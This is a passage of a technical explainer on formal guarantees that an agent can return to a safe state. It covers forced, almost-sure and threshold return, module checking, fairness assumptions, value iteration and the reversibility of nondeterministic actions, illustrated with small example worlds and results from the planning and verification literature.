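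Checking each formula takes more than computing the attractor. For the first, a computer searches backwards from the states outside the attractor, as it did from X for the reset property, and rejects every state that can reach one of them. For the second, it starts with the attractor and repeatedly removes states where every action might lead out of the remaining set. In the three-state graph this removes h and keeps s. For the third, it discards home states from which the agent cannot force its next step into the attractor, computes the attractor of the remaining home states, and repeats until nothing changes. In the same graph this discards h and leaves no home states. All three procedures take polynomial time, but Alur and colleagues prove that checking arbitrary ATL\* formulas can take doubly exponential time.

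### A gate with two passages

In the six-place world, the agent and the environment never have a real choice at the same moment. Now suppose the guard has two passages to watch, a left one and a right one. In each round, the agent picks a passage to take while the guard picks one to block, and neither sees the other's choice until both have moved. The agent gets home if they pick different passages. Otherwise it stays at the gate and they play again.

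This is a version of matching pennies. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes the same game with a snowball, which one player throws at one of two windows while the other stands behind one of them. No deterministic strategy forces success. At the gate, such a strategy makes the agent's choice in each round a function of the history, so some guard strategy blocks the passage the agent chooses every time. ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home is therefore false there, and the attractor search leaves the gate out because the guard has a move that blocks each of the agent's moves.

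The agent can do much better by tossing a fair coin in each round. It then has a 1/2 probability of getting through each time, whatever the guard does, so it gets home with probability one for the same reason as an agent that keeps pushing at the jammed door. The guard has no reliable deterministic strategy either, because if he fixes his choices in advance, some sequence of choices by the agent gets past him. Alur and colleagues note that in a turn-based structure, by contrast, one side always has a winning strategy.

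The coin helps only if the guard has to choose without seeing how it landed. If he could see which passage the agent was heading for and block it, randomness would be useless. De Alfaro and colleagues explicitly assume that the two players' choices in a round are statistically independent. An agent with a predictable random number generator might therefore have no guarantee.

The graph doesn't show which of these games the agent is playing. Alur and colleagues demonstrate this with a process that controls a variable x and an environment that controls a variable y. In one version, the environment chooses the next value of y without knowing the next value of x. In the other, it can make the next value of y depend on the next value of x. Both versions allow the same paths, but the environment can keep the variables equal forever only in the second. To check forced return, a designer therefore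 needs to know which choices the environment controls and how quickly it can react.

De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three strengths of guarantee in such games. Sure winning is forced return, and almost-sure winning is return with probability one. Limit-sure winning means the agent can make the probability of return as close to one as it likes, though it may not be able to reach one. In their example of limit-sure winning, the agent is trying to get home and is hiding behind a small hill from an opponent with a single snowball. In each round, the agent hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws. The agent gets home if it runs while the opponent waits, but is hit if it runs while the opponent throws. If the opponent throws while the agent is hiding, the snowball is gone and the agent can run home safely.

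Suppose the agent runs with some small probability p in each round. If the opponent never throws, the agent eventually gets home. If the opponent throws, the snowball hits the agent only if the agent runs in that round, which has probability p. The agent therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − p, and it can make p as small as it likes. This gives it threshold return at every level below one, but not almost-sure return. If it never runs while the opponent still has the snowball, the opponent can keep it from getting home by never throwing. If it might run in some round, the opponent can throw in the first such round, with a positive chance of hitting it.

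This gap depends on simultaneous choices. According to *A Survey of Stochastic Omega Regular Games*, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in turn-based games with chance, and all three kinds coincide in turn-based games without chance. The kinds also differ in how long the agent may have to wait. De Alfaro and colleagues show that when winning is sure, the agent can win within at most as many rounds as there are states. When winning is almost sure but not sure, only the expected number of rounds is bounded. When it is only limit-sure, even the expected number is unbounded. Their algorithms for the two weaker kinds take quadratic time, while the attractor takes linear time.

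### Environments that withhold their moves

Another approach, module checking, keeps the formula EF home but changes the test. It dates from the 1990s and divides a system's states into those the system controls and those the environment controls. Bozzelli and Murano (2017), in *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking*, describe it using a tree of all the system's possible futures. Whenever the environment controls the current state, it may withhold any of its moves as long as it leaves at least one, and each withheld move cuts a branch off the tree. The system passes only if the formula is true in every tree the environment could produce this way, including the full one.

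Ordinary CTL model checking evaluates EF home only on the full tree, which includes all the guard's moves, so the formula is true at G. Module checking also evaluates it on the tree where the guard never opens the gate. That tree has a single branch, G, G, G, …, so EF home is false and the gate fails the test. The door and the cliff fail in the same way if the environment controls them, and L passes.

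For EF home, module checking gives the same result as ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home in any turn-based game between the agent and its environment. If the agent can force its return, following the policy that does so leads home in every tree. If it can't, the environment can keep only the moves that stay outside the attractor, which leaves no path home. The same argument shows that a system passes module checking for AG EF home exactly when AG⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home is true.

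Module checking for CTL is not just a special case of model checking for ATL, though agreements like these make it look like one. Bozzelli, Murano and Peron (2020), in *Module Checking of Pushdown Multi-Agent Systems*, report that researchers commonly believed it was until a refutation in 2014. Yet Alur and colleagues had already written in 2002 that neither approach can express everything the other can. Bozzelli and Murano name two features of module checking that ATL lacks, and the gate illustrates both.

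The first feature is that the environment's strategy is irrevocable. The ATL formula ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩G EF home, evaluated at G, means that the guard has a strategy under which EF home always remains true. He can satisfy it by refusing forever, because the inner quantifier covers every path from the current state, including those on which he stops refusing. In module checking, a guard who withholds the opening move at every visit still lacks that move when EF home is evaluated, so EF home is false in his tree.

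The second is that the environment's strategy can be nondeterministic. Consider the requirement that return from G be either certain or impossible, written in CTL as AF home ∨ AG ¬home. Every deterministic guard satisfies it, because his strategy leaves only one path from G up to the first visit to home, and that visit either happens or doesn't. But module checking also includes a guard who leaves both moves open at every visit. In his tree, some branches reach home and one never does, so both halves of the requirement are false. An ATL strategy always selects a single move, so it cannot represent this guard.

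Module checking generally takes more computation than model checking. According to Bozzelli and colleagues, CTL model checking takes polynomial time, while CTL module checking is complete for exponential time. The increase comes from the formula, and for any fixed formula the time is polynomial in the size of the system. Recovery requirements tend to be short, so the extra time may matter less for them than for long specifications. Researchers have since combined the two approaches by testing ATL formulas on every tree the environment can produce. Bozzelli and Murano show that this takes exponential time for ATL, as module checking does for CTL, and triply exponential time for ATL\*. The ATL\* result corrects an earlier claim that the problem was no harder than CTL\* module checking.

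### The charge of excessive caution

The drawback of forced return is that it excludes the jammed door, even though return from there is almost sure. The attractor search treats an agent at B like one facing a hostile guard. This problem spreads through the whole model if a designer adds to every action a tiny chance that it fails and leaves the agent where it was. Climbing the ladder might then fail every time, so L would drop out of the attractor, and in any world the attractor would shrink to the home states. Few physical actions are reliable enough that a modeller could honestly leave out this chance of failure.

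The main reply is that worst-case analysis needs no probabilities, and at the gate the designer has none. Even at the door, the chance of success may not stay at 0.1. If each failed push jammed the door further and halved that chance, every push could still work, but the chances would add up to at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, or 0.2. The agent would then have at least an 80% chance of never getting home. The claim that it returns with probability one assumes that the door stays as it is, while a forced return from L requires only that the list of outcomes be complete.

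Wrongly adding an outcome to that list is also safer for forced return than for possible return. An extra outcome, such as the helicopter at X, can make EF home true, but it can't make forced return true, because the agent must succeed against it as well. Including every doubtful event therefore makes the verdict more pessimistic, and a positive verdict still holds if some of those events turn out to be impossible. A positive verdict can be wrong if the designer leaves out a possible outcome or gives the agent an action it doesn't have.

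Return that the agent can force has a practical advantage when engineers assemble a system from parts. Alur and colleagues note that if a component can force a result on its own, it can still force it within a larger system, because its strategy already allows for anything the other parts might do. EF home offers no such assurance, because the path home may depend on a move that the other parts never make.

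The deadline can matter too. A robot with enough power for ten pushes would fail to open the jammed door about 35% of the time. If the agent can force its return, the designer can compare the worst-case number of steps with the battery's capacity.

The door is still less dangerous than the guard. If the designer has good evidence that each push has a one in ten chance of opening the door, regardless of earlier pushes, then requiring forced return leaves out useful information. The case for forced return is most convincing when the agent has at least one action that an opponent cannot spoil, and either the environment includes others with their own interests or nobody can justify a probability.

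## The case for return with probability one or a set probability

Neither possible return nor forced return handles the jammed door well, because forced return rejects it and possible return accepts it along with the cliff. Researchers who verify Markov decision processes (MDPs) usually use a standard between the two. They let an agent rely on repeated attempts if those attempts eventually succeed with probability one, or at least with a probability high enough for the purpose.

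Planning researchers reached a similar position without using probabilities. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) gives the example of a robot that tries to pick up a block until it succeeds. Any attempt may fail, so in principle the robot could keep trying forever. A strong cyclic plan therefore requires that its executions can always still terminate and that any execution that does terminate has achieved the goal. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) places such plans between weak plans, which have some chance of success, and strong plans, which guarantee it. The paper also proves that its algorithms for all three are correct and complete.

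*Using Classical Planners to Solve Nondeterministic Planning Problems* (Kuter, Nau and colleagues, 2008) states the definition in terms of a graph of everything that can happen under a policy. Every state in the graph must have a path to a goal, and only goals may be dead ends. If the agent stops when it gets home, this means AG EF home is true in the closed loop. The policy of always pushing meets the definition at B, where the graph contains only B and H.

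### A search inside a search

To find a strong cyclic policy, a computer needs to know which outcomes the agent can recover from, but that is also what the search is supposed to discover. The solution is to assume at first that the agent can recover from every state, and then to correct the assumption:

1. Let W, the surviving set, contain every state.
2. Let Z contain the home states. Add a state to Z if some action there has all its outcomes in W and at least one outcome in Z. Repeat until nothing more can join Z.
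3. If Z is smaller than W, replace W with Z and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The second step is a backward search like the one for EF home, except that it ignores any action that might take the agent out of W. In fixed-point notation, the result is νW. μZ. (home ∨ Pre(W, Z)), where Pre(W, Z) contains the states with an action of the kind described in step 2. Here μ marks the least fixed point, which the inner search builds up from home, and ν marks the greatest, which the outer loop reaches by discarding states.

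In the six-place world, the search needs three rounds:

| Round | W at the start | Z at the end | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, L, B, G, C, X | H, L, B, G, C | X |
| 2 | H, L, B, G, C | H, L, B, G | C |
| 3 | H, L, B, G | H, L, B, G | none |

The first round keeps the cliff because a jump may end at H. The second round removes it because a jump may also end at X, which is no longer in W. The gate, G, stays only if the guard acts at random, for example by rolling a die. If he is an opponent, the search can add G to Z only when all his moves lead into Z. The first round then removes G, leaving H, L and B.

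The final round also gives a memoryless policy. Each surviving state outside home was added to Z because it has an action that keeps the agent within the surviving states and may bring it closer to home, so the policy takes that action whenever the agent is in that state. The search finds every state with a strong cyclic policy, because each state that such a policy visits has a path home made of actions that never lead outside the visited states. Every round except the last discards at least one state, and each round takes time linear in the size of the graph, so the total time is at most quadratic.

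Suppose an agent at B could also leave through a window, which takes it to H with probability 0.99 and to X with probability 0.01. The search would reject the window and select the door, however slow the door is, because strong cyclic planning puts avoiding dead ends above speed.

Kuter and colleagues find strong cyclic policies with ordinary planners, which assume that every action has one outcome. Their algorithm replaces each uncertain action with several actions, one for each outcome, as if the agent could choose among them. It uses the planner to find a path to the goal, and then paths from any outcomes that the first path left out. If the planner finds no path from an outcome, the algorithm rules out the action that led there. At C, the planner would first return a plan to jump and land at H. It would then find no path from X, and the algorithm would rule out the jump.

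With two of the four ordinary planners tested, this method was much faster than MBP, the planner of Cimatti and colleagues, at a robot navigation task and a block-stacking task. MBP was faster at a pursuit task, where its compressed representation of states was more effective.

### From a path home to probability one

Suppose that home is absorbing in a finite MDP, meaning that an agent that gets home stays there. A memoryless policy then returns the agent home with probability one exactly when AG EF home, the condition for a strong cyclic plan, is true in the closed loop. *Qualitative Properties in Markov Chains* (Katoen, 2006) gives this result for finite Markov chains, and the closed loop is a finite Markov chain.

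For one direction of the proof, suppose AG EF home is true. Let n be the number of states in the closed loop and p the smallest positive probability on any of its arrows. Wherever the agent is, its shortest path home has fewer than n steps, so it follows that path with probability at least pⁿ. It therefore has at least this probability of getting home in every block of n steps, whatever happened before. The probability that it has not reached home after k blocks is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

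For the other direction, suppose AG EF home is false. Then the agent has a positive probability of reaching some state with no path home. If it reaches that state, it never returns, so its probability of return is less than one.

Home has to be absorbing because otherwise an agent might go home and then walk to the cliff. It would have returned with probability one, but AG EF home would be false. Katoen shows that if home is not absorbing, the reset property AG EF home is equivalent to visiting home infinitely often with probability one, which is stronger than returning once. This equivalence holds in a finite closed loop where chance alone determines each step.

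Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, also gives the CTL formula A((EF home) W home), where W is "weak until". It means that on every path, return remains possible until the agent gets home, or for ever if it never does. In a finite Markov chain, this is equivalent to a single almost-sure return, without making home absorbing. A computer can check almost-sure return in such a chain, in time linear in its size, by making home absorbing and then running the same two backward searches as for the reset property.

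The proof also strengthens the case for checking AG EF home before choosing a policy. Suppose the formula is true over all the agent's choices in a finite world with random outcomes. Every reachable state then has a path home, and the agent's policy can be to always take the first action on a shortest such path. One of the outcomes of that action is a step closer to home, so every state in the closed loop still has a path home. The agent therefore returns with probability one.

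This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the six-place world, AG EF home is false at B because the agent could go home and then walk to the cliff, but the agent can still return from B almost surely. The shortest-path policy is not always a good one either. If a corridor led from B to the ladder, the policy would choose the door, which might lead home in one step, over the corridor, which would certainly lead home in two.

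### What the fairness assumption adds

The proof requires every arrow to have a positive probability but doesn't depend on what those probabilities are. A designer who knows that a door sometimes opens can therefore establish almost-sure return without measuring how often it opens. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, point out that the probabilities are sometimes unavailable to planners, hard to estimate or subject to change.

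Instead of using probabilities, planners can assume fairness, meaning that if the agent takes an action infinitely often in a state, each of the action's outcomes occurs infinitely often there. This rules out the path where the agent pushes at B forever without success. It also rules out a guard who always refuses, so a designer who assumes fairness at the gate excludes the case that could prevent return.

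*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes strong from strong cyclic planning by fairness. A strong policy must reach the goal on every path, while a strong cyclic policy must reach it only on every fair path. Earlier planners of each kind had their fairness assumption built into the software, but Rodriguez and colleagues let the designer specify which actions are fair. For example, the designer can treat pushing the door as fair and asking the guard as not fair.

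Fairness assumptions can also be conditional. Suppose an agent has to clear rubble from a tunnel, and its model records only whether any rubble remains. Each dig removes some, so repeated digging eventually clears the tunnel unless the agent keeps adding more. The designer can specify that digging is fair on any path where the agent adds rubble only finitely many times. Without that condition, a planner might accept a policy that digs and refills the tunnel forever.

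Fairness is nevertheless a weaker assumption than chance. Aminof and colleagues use an example with three places in a row: left, middle and right. From either end, the agent always moves to the middle, and from the middle it goes to either end. The goal is to be at the left end at some point and again two steps later. If the agent goes each way from the middle at random, it achieves the goal with probability one. The path left, middle, right, middle, repeated for ever, is also fair, because the agent goes each way from the middle infinitely often, but it never achieves the goal. Fairness requires each outcome to keep occurring but allows the outcomes to follow a pattern. Aminof and colleagues found that three published planning algorithms for goals of this richer kind had confused the two assumptions.

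When the goal is only to get home, Aminof and colleagues state that the two assumptions are equivalent for every policy with finite memory. Their example suggests that the claim should cover only memoryless policies. Suppose the left end has an exit to home, and the agent uses it only if it was also at the left end two steps earlier. With random moves, the agent gets home with probability one. But the repeating path is still fair, and the agent never uses the exit on it. This exception doesn't change which states have a way home, because whenever some policy returns with probability one in a finite MDP, a memoryless policy does too.

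### When a random scheduler replaces a friendly one

The block argument also applies to distributed systems. Devismes and colleagues prove that a weakly stabilizing system, in which recovery is always possible, recovers with probability one from every configuration if it has finitely many configurations and its scheduler chooses at random among the processes that can act. This stronger property is called probabilistic stabilization.

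Strong fairness, which gives every process its turn, is not enough to guarantee return. Devismes and colleagues give an example in which six processes in a ring are supposed to pass a single token around, but a fault has left two tokens on opposite sides. If the scheduler moves the tokens alternately, one step each, every process keeps getting its turn, but the tokens never meet and the ring always contains two. Gouda's version of fairness excludes this schedule because it requires that if a configuration of the whole system recurs infinitely often, every transition out of it does too. Devismes and colleagues show that for finite systems, convergence under Gouda's assumption is equivalent to convergence with probability one under a random scheduler.

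A synchronous scheduler activates every eligible process at each step, so it adds no randomness. The remedy is to have each process toss a coin when activated and act only if it comes up heads. This turns a finite weakly stabilizing system into a probabilistically stabilizing one under both synchronous and random schedulers.

The coin tosses must sometimes allow processes to act together. Devismes and colleagues describe two processes, each with a bit, that are home when both bits are true. If both bits are false, either process may set its own to true. If only one is true, its process may set it back to false. The processes can therefore recover from two false bits only by acting at the same moment, so they never recover under a scheduler that activates one process at a time. With fair coins and a synchronous scheduler, both act with probability 1/4 when both bits are false. The mean recovery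 time from that configuration is eight steps, including the steps spent resetting a bit after only one process acts.

Recovery can take much longer if the scheduler's probabilities are unfavourable. In *Probabilistic Stabilization under Probabilistic Schedulers*, Yamauchi, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2011) consider a two-process system whose scheduler activates both processes with probability ε and each one alone with probability (1 − ε)/2. The system recovers with probability one for every positive ε, but its mean recovery time grows without limit as ε approaches zero. For a class of memoryless schedulers, they show that a finite bound on the mean exists only if the system could recover from any configuration by repeatedly activating a single process, whichever one it is. Many weakly stabilizing systems do not meet this condition, including the pair with two bits.

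### Opponents, endless distances and fading chances

The block argument that a path home implies return with probability one depends on two bounds. Some path home must have at most n steps, and each of those steps must have probability at least p. If either bound is missing, the probability of return may be less than one even when a path home exists.

In the gate example there is no p, because the guard can refuse forever. The same problem can be hidden in a model with no opponent. Kuter and colleagues used a robot navigation task in which some doors are "kid doors", which a child may open or close after each of the robot's actions. They modelled the child as uncertainty in the outcomes of the robot's actions. A strong cyclic plan then works if the child opens and closes the doors at random, but not if the child always shuts the one the robot needs.

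The argument holds even if the environment is hostile to the agent and its probabilities change. Suppose some mechanism made the guard open the gate with probability at least 0.01 at every request, whatever had happened before. The agent would then get home with probability one, even if the guard chose the exact probability out of spite each time.

In an infinite world there may be no n. Suppose an agent's distance from home rises by one with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3 at each step. A repair shop's backlog behaves this way if new faults are twice as likely as repairs, with an empty backlog as home. Return is possible from every distance, so AG EF home is true. Let q be the probability that the agent ever gets one step closer to home than it is now. It may move closer at once, or it may move away and then have to make up two steps, so

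q = 1/3 + (2/3)q².

The equation's solutions are 1/2 and 1. The correct one is 1/2, because the probability of success within a given number of steps starts at zero and, by the equation, never exceeds 1/2 as the number of steps grows. An agent at distance n has to make up n steps one after another, so it returns with probability (1/2)ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand at distance ten.

Katoen's 2018 lectures use a walk of this kind to prove that no CTL formula expresses almost-sure return in all Markov chains, including infinite ones. The walk returns with probability one only if the probability of moving away is at most 1/2. The graph is the same whether or not this holds, and CTL formulas depend only on the graph. The formula A((EF home) W home), which expresses almost-sure return in finite chains, therefore fails to do so in some infinite ones.

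Chances that fade with each attempt can break the link even in a world that looks finite. Suppose attempt k succeeds with probability 1/(k + 1)², which is 1/4 for the first attempt, 1/9 for the second and 1/16 for the third. The probability that the first n attempts all fail is

(3/4)(8/9)(15/16)… = (n + 2)/(2n + 2),

and this tends to 1/2. Half of all runs never return, although another attempt could always succeed. A designer who drew the door as a single state with two arrows would miss this, because each failure changes the door and the true model has a new state for every attempt. The fairness assumption would be wrong here too, since it excludes a path that has probability 1/2.

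An agent can return with probability one even if its chance of success falls with each attempt. If attempt k succeeded with probability 1/(k + 1) instead, the first n attempts would all fail with probability 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. The agent would then return with probability one, although the mean number of attempts would be infinite. In general, when no attempt is certain to succeed, return has probability one exactly when the attempts' chances of success, each given that all earlier attempts failed, add up to infinity. A designer seldom knows enough about wear or fatigue to check this sum. Looking for evidence of a minimum chance is easier, for example by testing old doors as well as new ones.

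### How long the agent may have to wait

Even in a finite world where all the conditions hold, return with probability one may take too long to be useful. Let m be the mean number of pushes the agent needs at B. It always makes one push and must start again with probability 0.9, so m = 1 + 0.9m and m = 10. In about 12% of runs, the agent has not returned after 20 pushes, and in about 0.5% it has not returned after 50. No fixed number of pushes is enough for every run, but 66 are enough for 99.9% of runs, and after 132 the agent has yet to return in fewer than one run in a million.

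The mean time to return can vary enormously between systems that satisfy the same formula. If the way home leads through ten such doors and a failed push leaves the agent where it is, the agent needs 100 pushes on average. If every failure sends it back to the first door, it needs ten successes in a row, which takes about 11 billion pushes on average, or roughly 350 years at one push a second. AG EF home is true in both closed loops, and the agent returns with probability one in both.

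Engineers often combine a probability with a deadline, because an event that is certain to happen eventually may still happen too late. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of requiring that an airbag have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds.

A deadline can also change what the agent should do. Suppose an agent at B can either push the door or jump off the cliff, which takes it home with probability 0.7 and to X otherwise. Without a deadline it should push for ever. With a limited number of steps, it should push until the last one and then jump:

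| Steps left | Push every time | Jump at once | Push, then jump on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.998 |

The best policy depends on the time left, so it isn't memoryless. An agent with five steps left also gives up almost-sure return when it plans to jump on the last step. Jumping then is the right choice only if being outside at the deadline is as bad as being at X. If a rescuer could collect the agent from B the next day but not from X, the agent would do better to keep pushing.

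### Computing the best chance of return

Threshold return depends on the highest probability of getting home that any policy can achieve. Write v(s) for this probability at state s. It is 1 at home, and everywhere else it satisfies

v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all the next states s′. For each action, the agent averages the values of the possible next states, and it then picks the action with the highest average. At C the only action gives v(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × v(X).

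X has an arrow only to itself, so its equation is v(X) = v(X), which any number satisfies. The correct value is 0, because the best probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution. A computer can find X with the backward search for EF home and set its value to 0 in advance, which gives v(C) = 0.7. Once the agent's policy is fixed, setting the values of all such states to 0 leaves linear equations with a single solution.

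When the agent still has choices, linear programming can find the best values exactly. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), this is quite inefficient in practice, and the most prominent alternative is value iteration. Value iteration starts with a value of 1 at home and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recalculates every value from the previous ones. After n rounds, v(s) is the best probability of getting home within n steps. For the agent that can push or jump, this calculation produces the last column of the table, with values of 0.7, 0.73, 0.757 and so on. They approach 1, the best probability without a deadline.

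It is hard to know when to stop value iteration. Suppose each push has a one-in-a-million chance of opening a door, and a program stops when a round changes every value by less than a millionth. The first round gives a value of one millionth and the second adds slightly less, so the program stops and reports a probability of about two in a million, although the true probability of eventual return is 1. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* notes that until about ten years before it appeared, value iteration in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound stopping rule. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) observes that the method had still stopped close enough to the true value in most case studies up to then.

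Interval iteration solves the problem by also computing an upper bound, starting from 1, and stopping when the two bounds are close. The upper bound can get stuck if the agent is able to wait for ever. If the agent could wait at C as well as jump, each update would set the upper bound there to the larger of its current value and 0.7. The bound would stay at 1, although the best probability is 0.7. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes a remedy that first transforms the model's end components, which are groups of states where the agent can choose to remain for ever, without changing the best probability. *Optimistic Value Iteration* describes a method that runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound from the result and then checks the guess. If the check fails, the program has to try again, and difficult cases may need many attempts.

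Checking whether return has probability one avoids these numerical problems. PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, uses a separate graph algorithm to find the states where the best probability is exactly 1, and uses iteration for other probabilities. For the door that opens once in a million pushes, the graph algorithm gives the right answer immediately.

### Choosing the threshold

A model can establish that the best probability of return from C is 0.7, but not whether that is enough. The answer depends on what would be lost at X and what the agent hoped to gain by going to the cliff. If the only loss is a cheap robot, its owner can reasonably decide. If the robot might fall on someone, or a hospital needs it the next morning, the owner's judgement is no longer sufficient, and the people at risk or a regulator acting for them should have a say. Engineers can tell these people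 what each threshold would cost in time or in abandoned trips. (Researchers on safe exploration write δ for a threshold of this kind.)

Whoever sets the threshold also has to say whether it applies to each trip or to all trips together. If a robot returns from each trip with probability 0.99 and its trips are independent, it has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them. To have a 99% chance over all hundred, it would need a probability of about 0.9999 on each. With almost-sure return, the probability of being lost is zero on each trip and therefore zero over any number of trips.

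Thresholds are also more sensitive to errors in the model. If the way home led over ten cliffs and each jump succeeded with probability 0.99, the agent would get home with probability 0.90. If the true figure for each jump were 0.98, that probability would fall to 0.82, below the 0.9 a designer had promised. A similar error in the door's chance of opening would change the waiting time, but the agent would still return almost surely as long as that chance stayed above some positive minimum.

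## Undoing a single action: what each guarantee certifies and costs

In the examples so far, a designer picks the home state in advance. An agent deciding what to do next often needs to know only whether it could undo the action it is considering. Home is then the state the agent is in just before it acts. Planning researchers call this action reversibility, and they value it because a reversible action can't take an agent into a dead end unless the agent was already in one.

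*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible in a state s if the agent has a path back to s from every outcome. It is strongly reversible in s if the agent has a policy that, after any outcome, can stop only at s and always has a path to s.

Despite its name, strong reversibility follows the definition of a strong cyclic plan rather than a strong plan, as Med and colleagues point out in a footnote. It therefore guarantees return to s only under the fairness assumption. When the outcomes are random, this means almost-sure return, not forced return.

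The actions of the six-place world compare as follows:

| Action | Weakly reversible | Strongly reversible | Agent can force the undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from H to L | yes | yes | yes |
| Walk from H to B | yes | yes | no |
| Walk from H to G | yes | only if the guard is fair | no |
| Walk from H to C | yes | no | no |
| Push at B | yes | yes | yes |
| Jump at C | no | no | no |

Pushing the door is easy to undo, even though the door is an unreliable way home, because the agent either stays at B or lands at H, from which it can walk back to B. Jumping fails even the weak test. An agent that lands at H can return to C, but one that lands at X cannot, and weak reversibility requires a path back from every outcome of the action, even if the agent needs luck to follow it. Med and colleagues informally describe an irreversible action as one with no effects that an agent can undo. Their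 formal definition is broader and includes the jump, because a single outcome without a path back makes an action irreversible.

If every action is weakly reversible in every reachable state, the reset property holds with the starting state as home, because the agent has a path back from each step it has taken. The converse also holds, as it does for reversible Petri nets, because after any action the agent has a path to the starting state and from there to the state it was in before the action.

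### Airing a room

Med and colleagues use the example of a room with a window and a door. Airing the room requires a closed window and always leaves both the window and the door open. The agent can then close the window, which may break it, or try to close the door, which may stay open. No action repairs a broken window.

Airing is weakly reversible whether the door was open or closed beforehand, since the window may close without breaking. It isn't strongly reversible, because a break would be permanent. Airing itself has only one outcome, so all the uncertainty comes from the actions needed to undo it. An agent that checked only the outcome of airing would miss the risk of breaking the window when closing it.

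Now suppose the window can break only if the agent closes it while the door is open, because of the draught. If the door was closed before the airing, the agent can keep trying to close the door and then close the window safely. Airing is now strongly reversible from that starting state. The agent still can't force its return, because all its attempts to close the door might fail.

This safer method doesn't help if the door was open beforehand. After closing the door and then the window, the agent would have to reopen the door, and the only action that does this is airing, which also opens the window. The agent would have to close the window in the draught, so airing is still only weakly reversible from that state.

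### One policy for every starting state

An action is universally reversible if the agent can undo it regardless of which state the agent took it in. It is uniformly reversible if a single policy undoes it for all the starting states under consideration. Without uniformity, the agent may use a different policy for each starting state.

Med and colleagues show the difference with a coin. If the coin showed heads before a toss, the agent can undo the toss by tossing again until heads comes up, and if it showed tails, by tossing until tails comes up. Both policies work under the fairness assumption, so the toss is strongly reversible from either state. But no single policy undoes it from both, because the policies in this theory are memoryless. A single policy would have to stop at both heads and tails, so it would never toss the coin. An agent that remembered the original face could undo the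 toss from either state.

The room would have the same problem if the agent had a separate action for opening the door. It could then strongly undo the airing from either starting state by closing the door, closing the window and, if necessary, reopening the door. But once both are closed, the agent can no longer tell from the current state whether to reopen the door, because that depends on whether it was open before the airing.

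Med and colleagues prove that if an action may change a variable that its precondition doesn't fix, no single policy can strongly undo it from every state. Airing's precondition covers the window but not the door, so airing produces the same state whether the door was open or closed. A single policy can still weakly undo airing. It may close the window with or without closing the door first, so either original state is a possible result.

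Their other example is a machine that resets bowling pins. All the pins are standing after the reset, whichever ones were standing before. Rolling a ball might recreate the earlier arrangement by chance, so one policy weakly undoes the reset, but nothing guarantees that it will.

### Tests on twenty planning domains

Med and colleagues built their tests for the most demanding version of the question, which asks for one policy that undoes an action from every state. Each test looks at one action:

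1. Check whether the action changes only variables that its precondition fixes. If not, strong reversal by a single policy is impossible, and only the test for irreversibility in step 4 remains.
2. For each outcome, look for a sequence of actions that restores the precondition, as if the agent could choose how each action turns out. Use only actions that involve the precondition's variables. If every outcome has such a sequence, the action is weakly reversible.
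3. For a weakly reversible action, look for a strong cyclic policy for each outcome, and combine these policies if no two of them act in the same state.
4. For any other action, simplify the world by ignoring all the variables that the action doesn't involve. If some outcome has no way back even in this easier world, the action is irreversible.

A policy found in step 2 or 3 works from every state because it never reads or changes any other variable. The method can miss policies that use other variables, so it leaves some actions undetermined.

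The researchers ran the tests on one problem from each of 20 standard domains, for a total of 1,859 actions. The tests found 888 weakly reversible actions, 885 of which were also strongly reversible, and 159 irreversible ones. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, report that a published erratum reduced the strong results in two domains to weak ones, and that a second correction moved one irreversible action to the undetermined group. The corrected totals are 877 strongly reversible, 158 irreversible and 813 undetermined.

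The tests left 44% of the actions undetermined, though many of these may be reversible in practice. In Blocks World, where an agent stacks blocks, the tests classified only five of 190 actions. Nearly 600 of the undetermined actions failed step 1, which rules out a single strong policy for all starting states but not a separate policy for each one.

The close agreement between the weak and strong totals is limited evidence that the distinction seldom matters. An air-travel domain called Zeno Travel supplied 504 of the 888 weakly reversible actions, and two other domains supplied 282 more, so the results come mostly from a few kinds of action, repeated with different objects. Researchers wrote the domains to test planners, and nobody chose them as a sample of the situations agents face.

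On a laptop, the mean running times were 156 milliseconds for the weak test, 48 for the strong test and 186 for the irreversibility test. The strong test was the fastest, but it used a different planner and ran only on actions that had already passed the weak test.

### Why guarding against every outcome costs more

The worst cases are much harder than these running times suggest. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) measures difficulty against the length of a domain's description, which can be far smaller than the domain's graph.

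| Question about an action | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it weakly reversible, with or without a single policy? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible, with a policy for each starting state? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible with a single policy? | EXPTIME-hard, in NEXPTIME |

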